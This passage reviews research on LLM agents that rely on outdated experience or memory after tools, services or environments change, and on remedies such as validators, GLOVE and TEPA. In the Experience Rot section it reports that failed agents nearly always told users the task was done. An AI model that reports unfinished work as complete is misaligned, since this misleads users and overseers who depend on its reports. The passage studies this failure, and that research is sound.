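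The table shows average results for six models: Qwen3.8-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The last two columns show how often agents searched the documentation before making their first change.

| What changed, and where the agent could read about it | Success, no experience | Success, valid experience | Success, out-of-date experience | Searched, no experience | Searched, out-of-date experience |
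|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field or value, in the documentation only | 100% | 100% | 26% | 100% | 1% |
| Field or value, also in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% | 25% | 6% |
| Meaning of a number, in the documentation only | 88% | 100% | 42% | 70% | 0% |
| Meaning of a number, not explained anywhere | 63% | 100% | 23% | 35% | 1% |

In every row, agents with out-of-date experience did at least 40 percentage points worse than agents with no experience. Valid experience helped most when the documentation was incomplete, because agents without experience then had to guess.

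The first two rows nearly provide the comparison missing from the GLOVE benchmark, because they contain the same three changes and differ in whether the tool definition shows them. Showing the change raised success from 26% to 49%, but about half of the agents still failed when they could see the current field names or values.

The averages combine very different results from individual models. With incomplete documentation and out-of-date experience, the six models succeeded in 23% of runs on average, but Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded in 93%, GLM-5.3-Flash in 40%, and the other four in 2% or less.

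Users would rarely have learned of these failures from the agent. With complete documentation, 347 of the 348 failed runs with out-of-date experience ended with the agent reporting that the task was done. With incomplete documentation, 405 of 438 did, and in only 12 did the agent tell the user that the change hadn't taken effect. Xu and colleagues identified these messages by keywords, so the counts are approximate. Most of these agents had seen only the service's acknowledgement, which was the same for a correct call and a wrong one.

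### How experience replaces checking

Agents with experience rarely searched the documentation, whether their experience was valid or out of date. Skipping the search saves time and does no harm while the tool stays the same, but the agents had no obvious way to tell when it had become risky. About a quarter of the agents in each group referred to the earlier task in their reasoning or reply text before their first write (a call that changes stored data).

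Some failures occurred even though the tool definition already showed the new field, so a lack of searching doesn't explain them. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the definition no longer listed "duration_minutes" but used it anyway, evidently trusting its past success over the current definition. It reasoned, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

An agent could still catch its mistake by reading back what the service had stored. In the runs with complete documentation and typed definitions, which list each field and its type, 97 agents made an outdated call and then read back the result, and 94 succeeded. Another 184 made an outdated call without reading back the result, and 183 failed. Qwen3.8-Flash used the outdated form in 88% of its first writes, about as often as several other models, but it succeeded every time because it checked every result.

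Agents checked less as they gained experience. Their success rate after a change was 46% with one earlier task in the conversation, 33% with three and 26% with ten. Agents with ten earlier tasks never searched the documentation first.

Xu and colleagues also tested other ways of storing experience. In these tests, the final task depended on something from the first one, such as who belongs to "my review panel", so agents without memory nearly always failed. They measured the harm from a change as the success rate with valid experience minus the rate with out-of-date experience.

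| Where the agent kept its experience | Valid | Out of date | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation | 100% | 47% | 53 |
| Memory file | 99% | 72% | 27 |
| Retrieved notes | 96% | 76% | 20 |
| Reusable script with a note | 91% | 61% | 30 |

The retrieved notes are closest to an experience bank, and they had the lowest cost. Agents with notes searched the documentation more often, but Xu and colleagues did not test whether this explained the lower cost. Out-of-date notes were still far better than none in this test because they contained the names the agent needed. In at least 95% of runs, the first write had the right content, even if it used the wrong field.

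The source of the experience also affects what a test measures. When Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier task and included a step that read back the result, 84% of agents copied this step and 88% succeeded after the change. When the agents did the earlier task themselves, 30% read back the result and 46% succeeded. A benchmark with hand-written memories can therefore teach agents a checking habit they wouldn't have developed on their own.

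### Why every change runs in both directions

When the documentation was incomplete, agents without experience succeeded in every run if durations were in minutes, the more natural guess, but in only 17% of runs if durations were in seconds.

Agents with out-of-date experience averaged 15% over both directions of this change. Compared with that average, out-of-date experience seems to lower the score by 85 points if the final task uses minutes but by only 2 points if it uses seconds. A test in only one direction, such as GLOVE's "warm color" test, could therefore make out-of-date experience look either very harmful or almost harmless.

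When the change is tested in both directions, each version appears equally often in the final task, so an agent that always makes the same guess is right half the time. In line with this, when the documentation was incomplete, 47% of first writes by agents without experience used the other version's meaning. These agents succeeded more than 53% of the time, probably because some of them read back the result and corrected it.

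Running both directions also ensures that neither group gets an easier version, because each version is the final task equally often for agents with valid experience and agents with out-of-date experience.

### Failures that a validator can catch

Many tool changes lead to mistakes that a simple program can detect. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) changed the text that describes a tool without changing what the tool does. They renamed parameters, added outdated examples to descriptions, and offered the model additional tools with similar descriptions.

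Their repair method, SchemaShield-Lite, checks each call against the current tool definition. If the tool name is missing, it prompts the model to choose from the available tools. If a required field is missing or the arguments have the wrong structure, it sends the model the specific errors with a prompt to correct the call.

They tested it mainly with Qwen3.5-9B on 300 tasks from one benchmark and 200 from another. The table covers the tasks the model solved before the changes but failed afterwards.

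| Benchmark | New failures | Flagged by the validator | Fixed by the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-BENCH | 22 | 20 | 19 |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 45 | 45 | 33 |

The repair didn't break any correct calls, and asking the model again without the error details helped very little. But the method relies on the model naming a tool. Llama-4-Scout often left the name out, and the repair fixed only 1 of its 11 new failures on the second benchmark.

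The validator caught a smaller share of all wrong calls made after the changes, including calls on tasks the model had already failed before. It flagged 63 of 85 on the first benchmark and 73 of 84 on the second. The rest were valid calls with wrong content.

Renaming parameters lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on the first benchmark, while adding a similar tool lowered it by almost five. The small effect of renaming is consistent with *Experience Rot*, where agents without experience succeeded in 99% of runs with a new field name in the tool definition. Renamed fields had a large effect there when an agent had already used the old name successfully. Chattopadhyay and colleagues did not test agents that had used the old names before.

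A validator could catch an outdated "attendees" field if the new definition requires "guests", but it would miss a duration of 60 that now means seconds, because 60 is a valid number in both versions. The high share of detectable failures therefore applies to changes in names and tool lists, not to changes in meaning.

### Repairs that run and are still wrong

An agent or programmer can learn from an error that old code needs fixing, but not whether the fix is right. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies 73 repair tasks based on documented changes in the programming language Python, the JavaScript runtime Node.js and the database SQLite. In each task, a program had to keep meeting the same requirement after an upgrade.

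In one of these changes, Python's function for adding decimal numbers became more accurate. Adding 0.1 ten times used to give 0.9999999999999999 and now gives 1.0, so a company that compares new totals with stored ones may find mismatches. A test that adds 0.5 and 0.25 would not reveal the change, because the result is 0.75 in both versions.

In the main experiments, a repair was a choice among documented pieces of code, so Chen and colleagues could run every possible repair and measure how many wrong ones would pass a check before release. A check with typical inputs passed 41% of wrong repairs. Adding one input, designed from the release notes to trigger the change, reduced this to 6.5% without rejecting any more correct repairs.

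After seeing the results, the researchers compared changes that make old code raise an error with changes that alter the result while every call still succeeds. Tests with typical inputs missed 29.7% of wrong repairs for changes that raise an error and 57.1% for the others. Repairs were thus harder to check when the change raised no error, but adding an input aimed at the change lowered the figures to 5.3% and 8.0%, removing most of the difference. The 29.7% also shows that a wrong repair can replace an error with a wrong result that raises no error.

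These percentages depend on which wrong repairs the menu includes. With a larger menu, 27.8% of wrong repairs pass the check on typical inputs, instead of 41%. The percentages also don't measure how often a model chooses a wrong repair. In 456 attempts per model with typical inputs, between 22 and 98 wrong repairs passed the check, depending on the model. With the additional input, between 7 and 24 passed.

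In another test, models wrote whole programs. Of the wrong programs by gpt-oss-20b that ran without an error, 51.7% passed without the additional input and 11.4% passed with it. For GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, the share fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%, although this model wrote few wrong programs. One well-chosen input may therefore miss many of the mistakes that a more capable model still makes.

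### Which changes appear in real registries

Researchers designed the changes used in most of these experiments. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, also collected 107 naturally occurring changes. They studied skills, which are written procedures that an agent stores and reuses. A skill becomes outdated when a package or service it mentions changes. The 107 changes came from public records such as the package registries PyPI and npm, GitHub Actions and Docker Hub, and affected 22 skills.

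Fan and colleagues' benchmark, DriftBench, sorts changes into eight types: web addresses, version numbers, configuration, interface migrations, deprecated features, data formats, authentication and dependencies. The 107 natural changes cover five of these types, but Fan and colleagues do not report how many belong to each.

In Fan and colleagues' tests of a detection program, a set of text patterns for items such as version numbers, web addresses and container names found 78% of the natural changes but only 33% of the changes that a language model had generated for the benchmark. Most of the natural changes therefore involved something that a program can find by its form. This is partly because Fan and colleagues looked in registries, which record a new version number but may not record that a number is now in seconds.

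Their full monitor, SkillGuard, checks only the details that a skill depends on, so it checks a version number in an installation command but ignores one in a comment. In a scan of 49 real skills, 22 had at least one confirmed change. SkillGuard flagged 12 of these and two others that reviewers later judged to have changed. Fan and colleagues note that it can miss assumptions about behaviour that show only when the skill runs.

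Chattopadhyay and colleagues checked a much smaller sample, 11 entries from the official changelogs of Notion and Stripe. Six matched the description and parameter changes in the researchers' tests, three resembled the tools added in those tests, and two were larger redesigns. Changelogs, like registries, contain only the changes a company chose to announce.

None of these studies followed agents in everyday use through a silent change to a live service. The failure rates in *Experience Rot* apply once a change has happened. The natural changes in DriftBench don't show how often a deployed agent encounters a change that returns no error.

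## Agents that keep stale memories despite visible evidence

A visible change helps an agent only if the agent receives the evidence, connects it to the record it contradicts, and acts on the new state. Yin and Du's complete shopping trip contained no new evidence. Xu and colleagues' agent had the current tool definition but still reused a field that was missing from it.

Evidence can also exist without the agent seeing it. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes a memory that summarises an archived record. When a newer record replaces the archived one, the summary doesn't change and still links correctly to the old record. The agent sees the newer record only if it uses one of its limited checks on that memory. Other experiments avoid this problem by giving the agent the old and new information together.

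### A current map and an outdated description

In *When Memory Lies*, Yushi Sun and Yanjie Zhang placed agents on an 8-by-8 frozen lake where about a quarter of the tiles were holes. Each agent's memory had one sentence per tile, calling it safe or dangerous. The researchers then turned some safe tiles into holes and some holes into safe ice, always leaving a route to the goal. At every step, the prompt showed the whole current grid, so the agent never needed its memory.

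The experiment used three levels of change. The first scattered 5 to 7 changes across the map, which made 9.4% of the entries stale. The second clustered 12 to 16 attempted changes in small areas, which made 14.1% stale. The third changed pairs of tiles during the walk, and 14.3% of entries were stale by the end.

Four models made 250 walks in each condition, with the current grid given as text. An agent had no memory, its raw memory, or a memory from which the model had first removed the entries it judged stale. The model checked all 64 entries either in one pass or in batches of ten. For the clustered changes, the table shows the percentage of walks that reached the goal, then the percentage that ended in a hole. The remaining walks ran out of steps.

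| Model | No memory | Raw memory | Checked in one pass | Checked in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29 / 28 | 14 / 74 | 16 / 66 | 33 / 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 / 30 | 40 / 50 | 49 / 35 | 50 / 31 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80 / 8 | 80 / 12 | 78 / 10 | 82 / 10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 83 / 2 | 75 / 22 | 83 / 10 | 83 / 10 |

GPT-4o fell into a hole more than twice as often with raw memory as with none. Part of this gap arises because it ran out of steps in 43% of walks without memory, compared with 11% with raw memory. But of the walks that ended at the goal or in a hole, 16% succeeded with raw memory, compared with 51% without. The raw-memory walks that ended in a hole lasted 8.5 steps on average, while the shortest route to the goal takes 14. The agent evidently headed for the goal along a remembered route and fell in partway.

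Sun and Zhang didn't run a no-shift control, so they can't rule out that the long memory text itself distracted the agent. Distraction is unlikely to be the main cause, because the batched check left most of the entries in the prompt and still brought GPT-4o's deaths close to the level without memory.

Raw memory did not harm every model's performance. It barely affected Qwen3.6-Plus, and when tiles changed during the walk, GLM-5.1 succeeded slightly more often with raw memory than without it (96.8% compared with 93.2%). GLM-5.1's figures warrant some caution, though, because its success rates without memory and with either kind of check are identical at every level of change, which the paper doesn't explain.

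### Spotting a false entry and avoiding the hole

The same four models were good at finding stale entries when asked to compare the memory with the text grid, with an average F1 score above 0.88. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model flags most stale entries and few valid ones. GPT-4o could therefore usually tell from the grid which entries were stale, but it didn't do so reliably while choosing its next step. Checking ten entries at a time more than halved its deaths, but checking all 64 at once hardly helped.

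Sun and Zhang also replaced GPT-4o's judgments with perfect labels of which entries were stale. GPT-4o's success rate changed by no more than two percentage points at any level, so it still failed about two-thirds of the walks with clustered changes. It had also died in 28% of walks when it had no memory, even though the map marked every hole. Many of its failures were therefore navigation errors. The paper attributes some deaths without memory to "unobserved" holes, but this can't be right if the prompt always showed the whole grid.

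The paper also argues that agents stepped into holes after the check had removed the false entry. Its evidence is that every such death occurred in a run with an F1 score above 0.9, but a check can score that high and still miss the entry that led the agent into the hole. With nine stale entries, for example, a check that misses one and raises no false alarms scores 0.94. The comparison with perfect labels is better evidence.

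When the models received the same grids as images, Qwen3.6-Plus kept an F1 score of 0.89, but GLM-5.1's fell from about 0.90 to 0.07. GLM-5.1 flagged 4.5% of the entries that wrongly listed a hole as safe and 5.0% of those that correctly listed ice as safe, and it reported full confidence every time. A model may therefore be unable to detect a change that a person can see on the screen.

Sun and Zhang think GLM-5.1 could recognise the tiles but relied on its memory instead. A smaller navigation test casts doubt on this, because GLM-5.1 never reached the goal in 90 walks with images and no memory. It may have been unable to read the images well enough to navigate. With raw memory, it succeeded in 7% to 23% of walks, depending on the level of change. An outdated description can be better than none for an agent that can't read its surroundings, since most of the entries are still true.

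### A remark that makes an older memory false

The frozen-lake memory and the current grid describe the same tile in almost the same terms, but people rarely report changes in their lives so directly. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios in which a user's later remark implies, but doesn't state, that an earlier memory is no longer true. They call this "implicit conflict". It differs from hidden drift because the evidence is in the conversation that the model reads.

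In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same fact. For example, a user says they live in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact affects another. For instance, a user says they love their daily 10-mile bike ride to the office, and later complains that their doctor wants their leg in a cast for six more weeks.

The benchmark tests each scenario with three separate questions. For the cyclist, they are:

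1. A direct question: does the user still commute by bike?
2. A question with a false premise: since the user enjoys the daily ride, which new scenic route could they take tomorrow?
3. A natural request: what is the best way for me to get to the office for a meeting tomorrow?

The direct question tests whether the model connects the cast to the cycling, and the natural request tests whether it uses that connection when the request mentions neither. The conversations average about 150,000 tokens (word pieces) and consist mostly of unrelated sessions. Another model judged the answers and agreed with human judges in 95.8% of cases.

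The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for scenarios about the same fact and then for those where one fact affects another.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Natural request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 41 / 25 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 42 / 23.5 | 22.4 |
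| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Qwen3.5-27B recognised about twice as many outdated memories as it acted on. But the questions don't form a strict sequence, because GPT-5.4 handled natural requests better than direct questions when one fact affected another. A model can apparently plan around a user's broken leg in one answer and still say in another that the user cycles to work.

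Nearly every system accepted the false premise. This is partly excusable because the question is the latest thing the model reads and could mean that the leg has healed. Chao and colleagues tried to prevent this reading by dating the questions to a time when the new circumstances should still hold. Some of the scenarios are also debatable. In one, the model should conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland because they found a bark scorpion in a boot, but they might be travelling.

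More seriously, every question concerns a memory that has become false, so a system that doubted everything it remembered would do very well on the first two kinds of question. Matched scenarios in which nothing relevant changes would reveal such false alarms. *MemShift* (2026) comes closer to this design by using copies of a history that differ only in the shift. It also scores detecting a change separately from repairing the memory.

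### Storing a correction without using it

LightMem stores and retrieves notes from conversations. When Chao and colleagues asked it the direct question, the 20 notes it retrieved included the new evidence in 77.5% of cases, but the answer was still wrong in 56.1% of those. When the question contained a false premise, the answer was wrong in 99.0%. The problem began when LightMem stored the new remark. It retrieved the old memory at that point in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those memories for an update. The rest stayed in memory alongside the new remark, so the answering model had to choose between them.

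CUPMEM, a prototype by the same researchers, resolves the conflict before anyone asks a question. When a new remark arrives, a language model classifies each related memory as still current, historical, replaced by a new value, or unresolved. To catch indirect effects, CUPMEM also searches memories about other parts of the user's life. After a remark about an injury, for example, it checks memories about commuting. The answering model can use only memories that passed this review.

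CUPMEM did far better than any other system on false premises, but it answered fewer natural requests correctly than Gemini-3.1-pro did without a memory system. Marking the cycling memory as outdated stops the agent from recommending a bike route, but the agent still has to suggest a taxi. CUPMEM can also track only the kinds of facts on a fixed list. The tests include no scenarios in which nothing changes, so the results don't show how many true memories CUPMEM discards.

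### Old and new facts in the same prompt

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) examines a simpler conflict, between two versions of the same fact. It has 892 facts from the database Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Both versions name the cyclist, so similarity search has little basis for ranking the current one higher. On the 468 facts used for testing, similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of questions.

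A language model then answered each question from the five highest-ranked records, with or without their years. The table gives percentages for four ways of storing and ranking the records.

| Records and ranking | Current fact ranked first | Qwen2.5-14B, no dates | Qwen2.5-14B, dates | GLM-4.6, no dates | GLM-4.6, dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All versions, by similarity | 46 | 56 | 96 | 61 | 96 |
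| All versions, top two reordered by date | 93 | 33 | 96 | 68 | 94 |
| All versions, newest first | 99 | 33 | 98 | 68 | 96 |
| Only the newest version | 99 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 97 |

The last two rows have the same record in first place for every question, so the large gap between them when dates are absent must come from the older versions further down the list. A measure based only on the first record would give the two methods the same score.

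When two undated records contradict each other, only their order might show which is current, so the low scores without dates don't mean that the models ignored visible evidence. Order did affect Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy. Putting the newer of the two most similar records first lowered it by 23 points. But when Murshed reversed the order of the same five records, the method raised accuracy by 14 points compared with the plain similarity search.

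Once the records had dates, both models answered at least 94% of questions correctly with every method. This is much better than in *STALE*, but the task is also much easier. The dated records have similar wording and differ in a team name and a year, and the models don't have to make inferences such as how a leg cast affects a commute.

### What each repair depends on

Sorting by date works only if the dates are right. When Murshed shuffled the dates, reordering the top two records by date put the current fact first for 48% of questions, down from 93%. Overwriting old versions worked without dates but required records to arrive in the right order. In one variant that matched records by name, shuffling their arrival order reduced that share from 97% to 47%.

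If an outdated report arrives late, a memory system that overwrites earlier records replaces the correct record with a false one. The answering model then has no evidence of the conflict, which would have been visible if both records had been kept.

Overwriting also requires the system to identify when two records are about the same person. When every later record used a short form of the name, such as a surname, the version that required exact name matches put the current fact first for 17% of questions. Looser matching, applied both when storing records and when reading questions, raised this to 83%. Both versions had the new record, but the exact-name version usually failed to link it to the old one.

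Murshed also tested existing memory systems on 150 facts, with Qwen2.5-14B managing the memories and answering the questions. Graphiti marked 157 records as invalid in a stream with 179 replacements, which suggests that it detected most changes. But its default search did not use these marks, and the model answered 59% of questions correctly. Ranking valid records first raised this to 89%. Another method, ERASE, edits or deletes old records when a new one arrives. For about 13% of facts, it returned no version of the fact. This fell to about 1% when GLM-4.6 made the edits.

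### Overall accuracy and recovery after a change

Overall accuracy can mislead in the same way as total wins in the planet game. Suppose one memory method succeeds in 90% of tasks before a change and 40% after it, while another succeeds in 75% before and 70% after. If four-fifths of the tasks come before the change, the first method averages 80% and the second 74%, even though the second is much more reliable after the change.

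*ShiftBench* (Zhang, 2026), a workshop paper, ranks memory methods by overall accuracy and by recovery after a shift, and finds that the two rankings disagree on two existing memory benchmarks, LoCoMo and HaluMem-Long. It compares the rankings with a correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the opposite order. For methods based on word matching, the correlation was −0.30 on LoCoMo after an interruption. On HaluMem-Long it was 0.02, so overall accuracy gave almost no indication of which method would recover best.

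Papers also use "recovery" to mean different things. *AgentChangeBench* measures how long an agent takes to adapt when a user's goal changes during a task. GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the goal changes in airline-booking tasks, and Gemini from 48.6%. *Which Memory Operation Drives Recovery?* switches from coding tasks to mathematics, and this switch need not make any stored solution false. A good recovery score on such a test may show that an agent can learn new tasks, but not that it can abandon a stale memory.

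The tests with stale memories mostly concern maps and personal facts, and none includes a reward reversal, so they provide limited evidence about hidden drift. On the frozen lake, an agent could find every false entry by comparing its memory with the current grid, but that comparison wouldn't reveal a swap of goal values that the grid didn't show.

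## Trials of forgetting, probing and instructions as remedies

To recover from a hidden change, an agent has to act, notice that the result contradicts its records, and then deal with those records. GLOVE tests doubtful records. Other remedies remove old records without testing them, or instruct the agent to switch after a failure.

### How GLOVE repairs a memory

Yin and Du add GLOVE to an existing memory system. After each action, it goes through four steps:

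1. GLOVE collects the records with the same action and a matching situation.
2. If the new outcome is rare in those records several times in a row, GLOVE starts a check.
3. The agent returns to the same situation and repeats the action a set number of times.
4. GLOVE deletes all the matching records and stores the fresh outcomes instead.

Suppose an agent in the two-goal grid has nine records of reaching the left goal for 1 point. After the swap, the same step earns 0.5. None of the nine records shows this outcome, so the agent repeats the step and gets 0.5 again. GLOVE then replaces the nine old records with the new one.

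The repair removes the agent's reason for going left but doesn't give it a reason to go right, where the record still shows 0.5.

Some actions, such as payments, are hard to undo and repeat. For these, GLOVE hides the contradicted records and puts the situation and action on a waiting list. It then collects evidence whenever the agent happens to meet the situation again or receives later feedback. Once it has enough evidence, it replaces the records as before. The robot in the cardboard maze used this version.

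The agent recovered more slowly when it could not repeat actions. On the frozen lake with moved holes, it recovered at episodes 26 and 45 when it could repeat actions, and at episodes 32 and 54 when it had to wait. If each phase lasted twenty episodes, as in the main tests, recovery took 5 or 6 episodes with repetition and 12 to 14 without it.

### Gains after visible changes

The table shows success rates in percent after the second visible change, averaged over the four memory designs.

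| Model | Shop, without GLOVE | Shop, with GLOVE | Lake, without GLOVE | Lake, with GLOVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 92.5 | 11.2 | 76.2 |
| Grok-3 | 7.5 | 93.8 | 11.2 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.2 | 93.8 | 0 | 70 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 88.8 | 0 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.5 | 86.2 | 13.8 | 75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 75 | 1.2 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.8 | 71.2 | 0 | 68.8 |

These gains are large and appear with every model. In Mountain Car, the drift had done little harm, so GLOVE had little to repair.

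GLOVE sometimes lowered success rates. On the first changed lake map, Grok-3 with Voyager succeeded in 95% of rounds without GLOVE and 70% with it. Yin and Du suggest that the extra checks disturbed agents that were already coping. After the first change in the shop, GLOVE lowered the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B with MemoryBank from 30% to 15%. Yin and Du think small models are less able to use corrected records.

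### Gains after hidden changes

The "warm color" scores of GPT-4o, Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B again show roughly how often each agent bought the wrong colour. Without GLOVE, all sixteen memory agents using these models bought the wrong colour at least fourteen times after the change. With GLOVE, ten did so at most twice, three did so four to nine times, and three never switched.

The gains in the two-goal lake are harder to interpret. After the swap, GPT-4o with plain retrieval scored 50 without GLOVE and 97.5 with it. But the agent with GLOVE had scored only 35 before the swap, so it may already have been choosing the goal that the swap made better. The same doubt applies to the 21 of 28 agents with GLOVE that scored 50 or less before the swap.

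The other seven must have reached the better goal before the swap. Three of them, two with GPT-4o and one with Grok-3, scored between 92.5 and 97.5 afterwards, so they visited the wrong goal at most three times. Among the agents without GLOVE, none that had found the better goal scored above 57.5. This is good evidence that GLOVE can help after a reward reversal, though it comes from only three agents with one run each.

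The remaining four used Qwen3-30B. They scored 85 before the swap and 40 or 50 after it, almost the same as the 37.5 or 50 the model scored without GLOVE. Yin and Du don't explain this failure.

Three of the four scored exactly 50, as they would if they never left the formerly better goal. GLOVE may have corrected that goal's record, leaving a memory that showed half a point in both directions. In Yin and Du's worked example, the agent responds to such a memory by exploring, but Qwen3-30B may have kept to its usual route. Its memory after the swap would show whether the problem was the repair or the agent's response to it.

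### What the checks cost

Yin and Du counted every interaction with the shop in the test with the advertisement page, using MemoryBank.

| Phase | Without GLOVE | With GLOVE | Direct probes in the GLOVE total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 116 | 118 | 0 |
| After the first change | 128 | 254 | 86 |
| After the second change | 136 | 419 | 151 |

GLOVE added almost no interactions while the shop stayed the same, but it doubled their number after the first change and tripled it after the second. The direct probes account for only part of the increase. The paper doesn't break down the rest, which may include the steps needed to get back to the right page.

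GLOVE may still have reduced the number of interactions per success. The table doesn't name the model, but GPT-4o with MemoryBank succeeded in 4 of 20 rounds after each change without GLOVE. With GLOVE, it succeeded in 18 after the first change and 17 after the second. At these success rates, interactions per success would have fallen from 32 to 14 after the first change and from 34 to 25 after the second.

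### Six simpler rules and a deadlock

GLOVE's agents get extra interactions and a new way of updating memory, so either could explain the gains. To separate the two, Yin and Du compared GLOVE with six simpler update rules, using Qwen3-30B on the lake with moved holes.

In one test, each method played twenty rounds on each changed map. In the other, each method had 310 interactions after the first change. GLOVE used 280 of these on the task and 30 on checks, while the other methods could use all 310 on the task.

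| Method | What it does with old records | Successes on first map | Successes on second map | Successes in 310 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLOVE | Tests and replaces them | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 31 |
| LatestOverwrite | Keeps the latest outcome of each move | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 16 |
| RecentK | Keeps the latest three | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 16 |
| SlidingWindow | Estimates probabilities from the latest five | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 14 |
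| RecencyWeighted | Gives older outcomes less weight | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 12 |
| PageHinkleyReset | Clears a move's history when a detector finds a change | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 14 |
| PeriodicRefresh | Clears the whole memory every 30 steps | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 18 |

Five of the rules worked fairly well on the first changed map and failed completely on the second. Yin and Du call the reason a "self-confirming exploration deadlock":

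1. The first change puts a hole below one of the agent's usual tiles. The agent steps down, falls in and records the result.
2. It finds another route and stops stepping down there.
3. The second change makes the tile below safe again. Judging by the zeros, it also blocks the agent's new route.
4. The agent's latest record still warns of a hole, so it never steps down and never finds out that the record is false.

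Keeping fewer old records doesn't solve this problem, because the false record is the newest one the agent has for that move. A change detector doesn't help either, since it receives no new outcomes to examine. With LatestOverwrite, the agent took 381 actions on the second map and never chose to go down. That is about 19 actions per round, just below the limit of 20, so it seems to have wandered until the limit ended most rounds.

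PeriodicRefresh escapes the deadlock by forgetting the warning, but it also forgets the safe route. It had 18 successes in 310 interactions, more than in the forty rounds of the first test, probably because falling into a hole ends a round early and leaves time for more attempts.

Yin and Du write that GLOVE can test a suspect record even if the agent avoids the action. But the procedure they print checks only an action the agent has just taken, so it doesn't explain how GLOVE came to retry the move.

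The comparison shows that extra interactions alone weren't enough. But it omits an obvious alternative, a rule that keeps the latest outcome and occasionally retries a move it has been avoiding, much like the exploration bonus in Sutton's mazes.

It also covers only explicit drift. If rewards don't vary by chance, LatestOverwrite would correct the old goal's record after a single visit, just as GLOVE does. It is not yet known whether GLOVE has any advantage over simple overwriting after a reward reversal.

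### Deleting records that stop being useful

Most of the simpler rules forget records by age. Xiong and colleagues instead chose which records to keep based on how good or useful they were. They first compared four ways of adding records, using GPT-4o-mini. The table gives each agent's accuracy or success rate in percent.

| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
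| Only its starting examples | 17 | 41 | 60 |
| Every finished task | 13 | 32 | 60 |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31 | 37 | 61 |
| Tasks that matched the correct answer | 39 | 51 | 63 |

Two of the three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. An agent that retrieves a wrong answer tends to copy it, then stores the copy, which can mislead it again later. The strictest filter prevented much of this, but it compared each result with the correct answer, which a deployed agent usually doesn't have.

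Xiong and colleagues then combined selective addition with two deletion rules. One removes records the agent has rarely retrieved recently, and the other removes records that led to poor results when used as examples. Selective addition and deletion together raised performance by an average of 10 percentage points compared with storing everything. Xiong and colleagues also report that the deletion rules helped agents adapt when the mix of tasks changed.

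That shift didn't make any records false, so it doesn't test how well the rules work after a reward reversal. A filter on new records can't help after a reversal, because the stale record was correct when the agent stored it. Deleting rarely used records wouldn't help either, because the agent keeps retrieving the stale one.

Deleting records based on their usefulness could work, but it might be slow. If a record's score is its average result over all uses, then after fifty successes it would take fifty failures to bring the score down to one half. A score based only on recent uses would respond much sooner.

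### Revoking records after a reversal

*TEPA* describes a memory that uses recent results in this way. Each record has a key that identifies its subject, such as a type of file, and a value, such as the tool that works for it. When new evidence has the same key but a different value, it counts against the old record.

With s pieces of supporting evidence and f pieces of conflicting evidence, TEPA estimates the chance that a record is still valid as

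q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

It revokes a record if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. A record with 20 supporting results would need 49 conflicting ones to be revoked this way, so a second rule revokes a record once its recent success rate is below 0.34, with at least three results available. Revoked records go into an archive, where the agent no longer retrieves them. They can become active again if the environment's old rule returns, whereas GLOVE deletes them.

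The main test had 160 tasks and 50 repetitions. In one phase, the hidden rule that determined which tool worked was completely reversed. The table shows success rates in that phase, first with simulated tools and then with real files.

| Memory | Simulated tools | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 29.8% |
| Keeps everything | 21.0% | 20.3% |
| Keeps the latest successful value | 21.0% | 20.3% |
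| Clears everything after a failure | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| TEPA | 95.0% | 95.0% |

The third row shows a weakness of memories that store only successes. When the old tool stops working, the failure doesn't overwrite anything, so the agent keeps trying the same tool. TEPA without revocation did no better, with a success rate of 21.1%.

This is strong evidence that revocation can work after a hidden change, but the test conditions were favourable. A fixed program, rather than a language model, chose the actions, and the keys were given in advance. The agent also seems to have had an easy way to find the new tool, which the evidence supplied after each task may have identified. By default, TEPA proposes a new record only after three supporting results. With a 31% chance of success per guess, collecting them would take about ten attempts, and the failures among those would be hard to reconcile with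 a 95% success rate.

Noise would also be a problem for the second revocation rule. If the rule considers the last three results, two failures are enough to revoke a record. An option that wins 80% of the time loses at least two of three attempts about 10% of the time, so the rule would often discard a record that was still right.

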